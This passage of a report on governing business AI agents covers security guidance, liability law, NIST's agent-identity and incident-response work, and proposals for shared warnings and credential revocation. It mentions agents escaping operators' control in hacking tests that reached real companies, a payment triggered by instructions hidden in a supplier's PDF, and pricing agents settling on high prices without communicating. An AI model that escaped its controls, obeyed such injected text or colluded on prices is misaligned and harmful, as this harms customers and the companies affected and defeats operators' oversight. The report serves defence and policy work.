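Many of the recommendations are familiar controls, such as least privilege, separate identities and human approval for high-impact actions. The agencies also advise companies to expand an agent's access in phases, keep a list of approved outside components, and rehearse their response to a compromised agent. Companies should define legal accountability for their agents in their own policies. Such a policy is useful inside a company, but it can't bind a vendor that hasn't agreed to it.

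The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But in the same document they recommend special credentials for high-impact actions, and approval by both a person and several agents for high-stakes ones. They presumably expect some organizations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise. They also note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defense.

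Some companies are close to following this advice. According to the Gradient Institute's consultations with industry, companies in mid-2026 mostly used internal agents for work that people or software could check, and customer-facing agents for narrow tasks with strict limits. Few had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business. But the consultations covered only a selection of firms, including insurers and financial companies under strict rules. The October survey that Zorz reported suggests that many companies are giving AI more freedom. Some agents already deal with other companies. Agents from the software firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, although people still represent the suppliers.

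The invoice agent would fail a strict reading of the low-risk rule, because payments are hard to reverse. It could still match invoices and prepare a batch of payments for the finance manager to send. That would keep much of the time savings, as long as she actually checked the batch.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to handle agent security within their existing cyber security programs, because AI systems are still IT systems, which run on networks and face many of the same threats. The Gradient Institute argues that governing several agents takes more than scaling up the rules for one, because some failures come from how agents interact, even when no agent is faulty. For example, sellers' pricing agents might each learn that rivals match every price cut, and all settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Customers would pay too much, and a security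 team looking for intruders would not detect the problem.

The agencies' view better fits the failures that companies have reported, because stolen tokens, excessive permissions and badly isolated networks are ordinary security problems, whatever software is involved. But security rules can't settle whether a deal between two agents should stand, or who should pay for it. The two positions also overlap. The agencies accept that checking components one at a time isn't enough, and the Gradient Institute expects old practices such as separation of duties and supplier checks to still apply.

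### What binds companies today

All of that guidance is voluntary. Most of the law that applies to these failures is more general, and much of it was in force before companies began using language-model agents.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So an American buyer in the server purchase would probably be bound, unless the marketplace's terms provided otherwise. Legislators had much simpler programs in mind, so courts may still have to decide what happens when a language model exceeds its instructions.

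Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that somebody else was at fault, so the law doesn't settle how to divide liability among the operator, the vendor and the model's maker.

Breach-notification law assigns duties to companies along the chain, but only for certain data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, normally gives a company 72 hours to notify its regulator after learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. A vendor that processes the data on the company's behalf must tell the company about a breach without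 undue delay. The vendor also needs the company's authorization to bring in another processor, and stays liable to the company for that processor's work.

These duties can apply even when there is no attacker. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental destruction, so an agent that wiped European customers' records could trigger them. A wrong payment or a leaked product design wouldn't, unless it exposed personal data. The deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of the breach, which in Salesloft's case was months after the attacker got in.

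Financial firms in the EU have stricter duties. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers and report major incidents. They remain fully responsible for meeting these rules when they outsource work, including to the vendor of an AI agent. The manufacturer in the invoice example has no equivalent duty under this law. In August 2025, a Reserve Bank of India committee similarly recommended that regulated firms stay liable for customers' losses, according to Mohanty.

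For most other losses between businesses, the contract largely decides who pays. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. Suppose the manufacturer pays $12,000 a year for its agent and can't recover the $413,820 it overpaid. With a one-year cap, the manufacturer would still lose $401,820, even if the vendor were entirely to blame.

The unpaid supplier has a contract only with the manufacturer. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion were in much the same position, as customers of PocketOS but not of Cursor or Railway. Claims usually have to pass from one contract to the next, and each contract's liability cap can reduce the amount recovered. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let individuals, but not companies, claim directly from the maker of defective software sold after December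 9, 2026, so neither the supplier nor a rental firm could use it.

Before signing a contract, a company can ask the vendor for prompt notice of any exposed credential, access to the logs of the company's own agent, and a higher liability cap for losses from stolen tokens. Large customers may get these terms, but small ones usually have to accept the standard contract.

Few of the rules above mention AI agents. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use and sector, and Mohanty argues that risk assessments should also consider what makes agents different, such as their autonomy and access to tools. The paper quotes a definition of agents from Vietnam's AI law, but it cites a September 2025 draft, and a definition alone doesn't make anyone responsible for a failure. Singapore published a framework for agents in January 2026, but that is voluntary too.

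### What NIST has and hasn't finished

NIST's guidance could eventually shape contracts and court cases, because it gives people a standard to point to. Its work on agent identity hasn't got that far. The February concept paper from NIST asked how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, without answering the question. Galluzzo refers to a planned demonstration project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which is part of NIST. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still calls it a "potential" project and asks whether a demonstration would be the best approach. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "artificial intelligence".)

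The center has published a summary of the comments it received and now accepts feedback with no deadline. It has yet to publish a draft project description. The October design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), are a blog post, not a standard. The closest finished document is a set of guidelines on tokens in general, which NIST (2026) completed in September to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Companies can use these guidelines now for their agents' tokens.

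NIST has moved faster on agents that escape their operators' control. With NSA and CISA, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) in October, after the hacking tests that reached real companies. The last three of its ten voluntary practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

The document defines an incident narrowly, as a significant action that breaches the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. Many of the escaped hacking tests would probably qualify. A payment triggered by hidden text in a supplier's PDF would not, because an attacker gave the instruction. The theft of an agent's tokens would not qualify either. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also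 apply to companies that use such agents.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly fair when applied to the October practices. They do ask operators to work with the companies an agent has harmed, but they are voluntary, so a victim can't enforce them. A victim may also not learn of an intrusion unless someone tells it, since some victims of the escaped hacking tests hadn't noticed the intrusions.

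### Can companies share warnings and revoke access together?

Incident reports can help other companies avoid the same mistake, or warn a victim in time to act. These purposes call for different reporting systems, because a report meant for learning can be anonymous and arrive months later, while a warning has to identify the exposed credential or the wrong payment and is most useful within hours.

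Mohanty proposes voluntary, non-punitive reporting so that people can learn from failures. The reports would be spread over several systems and would inform risk assessments. US aviation offers a good precedent. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and regulators waive many penalties for people who file them. No reporting system for AI agents is as well established, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* predicts that companies will keep quiet to protect their reputations.

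Removing penalties might encourage more companies to report, but it wouldn't help those that never noticed a failure. Voluntary reporting also does little for a victim whose supplier stays silent. The Gradient Institute instead suggests that companies whose agents work together make incident reporting a condition of taking part and agree on a joint response plan in advance. This proposal is better for getting companies warned, although it covers only those that sign the agreement. One technology executive told Mohanty that fear of antitrust investigations already discourages companies from coordinating, so the agreement should specify what competitors may share.

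Several related ideas have had some kind of trial:

| Proposal | Closest known trial |
|---|---|
| Linked records of each step an agent takes | None described; Mohanty says the idea is "still in its infancy" |
| Detecting patterns across companies | In 2025, 13 banks tested shared fraud detection through the payment network Swift, without sharing customer data |
| Showing every party that an agent made a payment | Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 |
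| Revoking access across companies | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens; Zhu and Wang ran a small test without outside services |
| Stopping agents across several platforms | Stock exchanges already halt trading, but the Gradient Institute found no equivalent for agents |

None of these trials tested the whole process, from one company noticing a fault to every affected company cutting off access. The Drift revocation came closest in real use, but it did not cover the keys that customers had to revoke themselves.

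Mohanty's linked records, which resemble a hash chain, would help a regulator trace a failure to its source afterwards. The paper doesn't propose a way to revoke access between companies, which would matter more while the failure was still spreading. In its example, an attacker creates false accounts through a bank's onboarding agent. A second agent approves credit for them, and a third sends the money abroad. A complete record would show how the fraud happened, but the bank would also need other institutions to freeze the money.

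Revoking a credential is harder when agents from unrelated companies interact without a shared platform. The issuing company may not know everyone who accepts the credential, so it cannot reliably tell them all that the credential is no longer valid. Existing systems often rely on credentials that expire quickly. The Gradient Institute notes that these suit agents on short tasks better than agents that run for months, which have to keep obtaining new ones.

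An emergency stop across several platforms would also raise legal problems. It could prevent a lot of damage if the alarm were real, but a false alarm would cut off companies whose agents were working normally, and they might sue the operator that triggered the stop. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, it is unclear what legal protection that operator would have, and no standards body has yet brought the platforms together to work it out.
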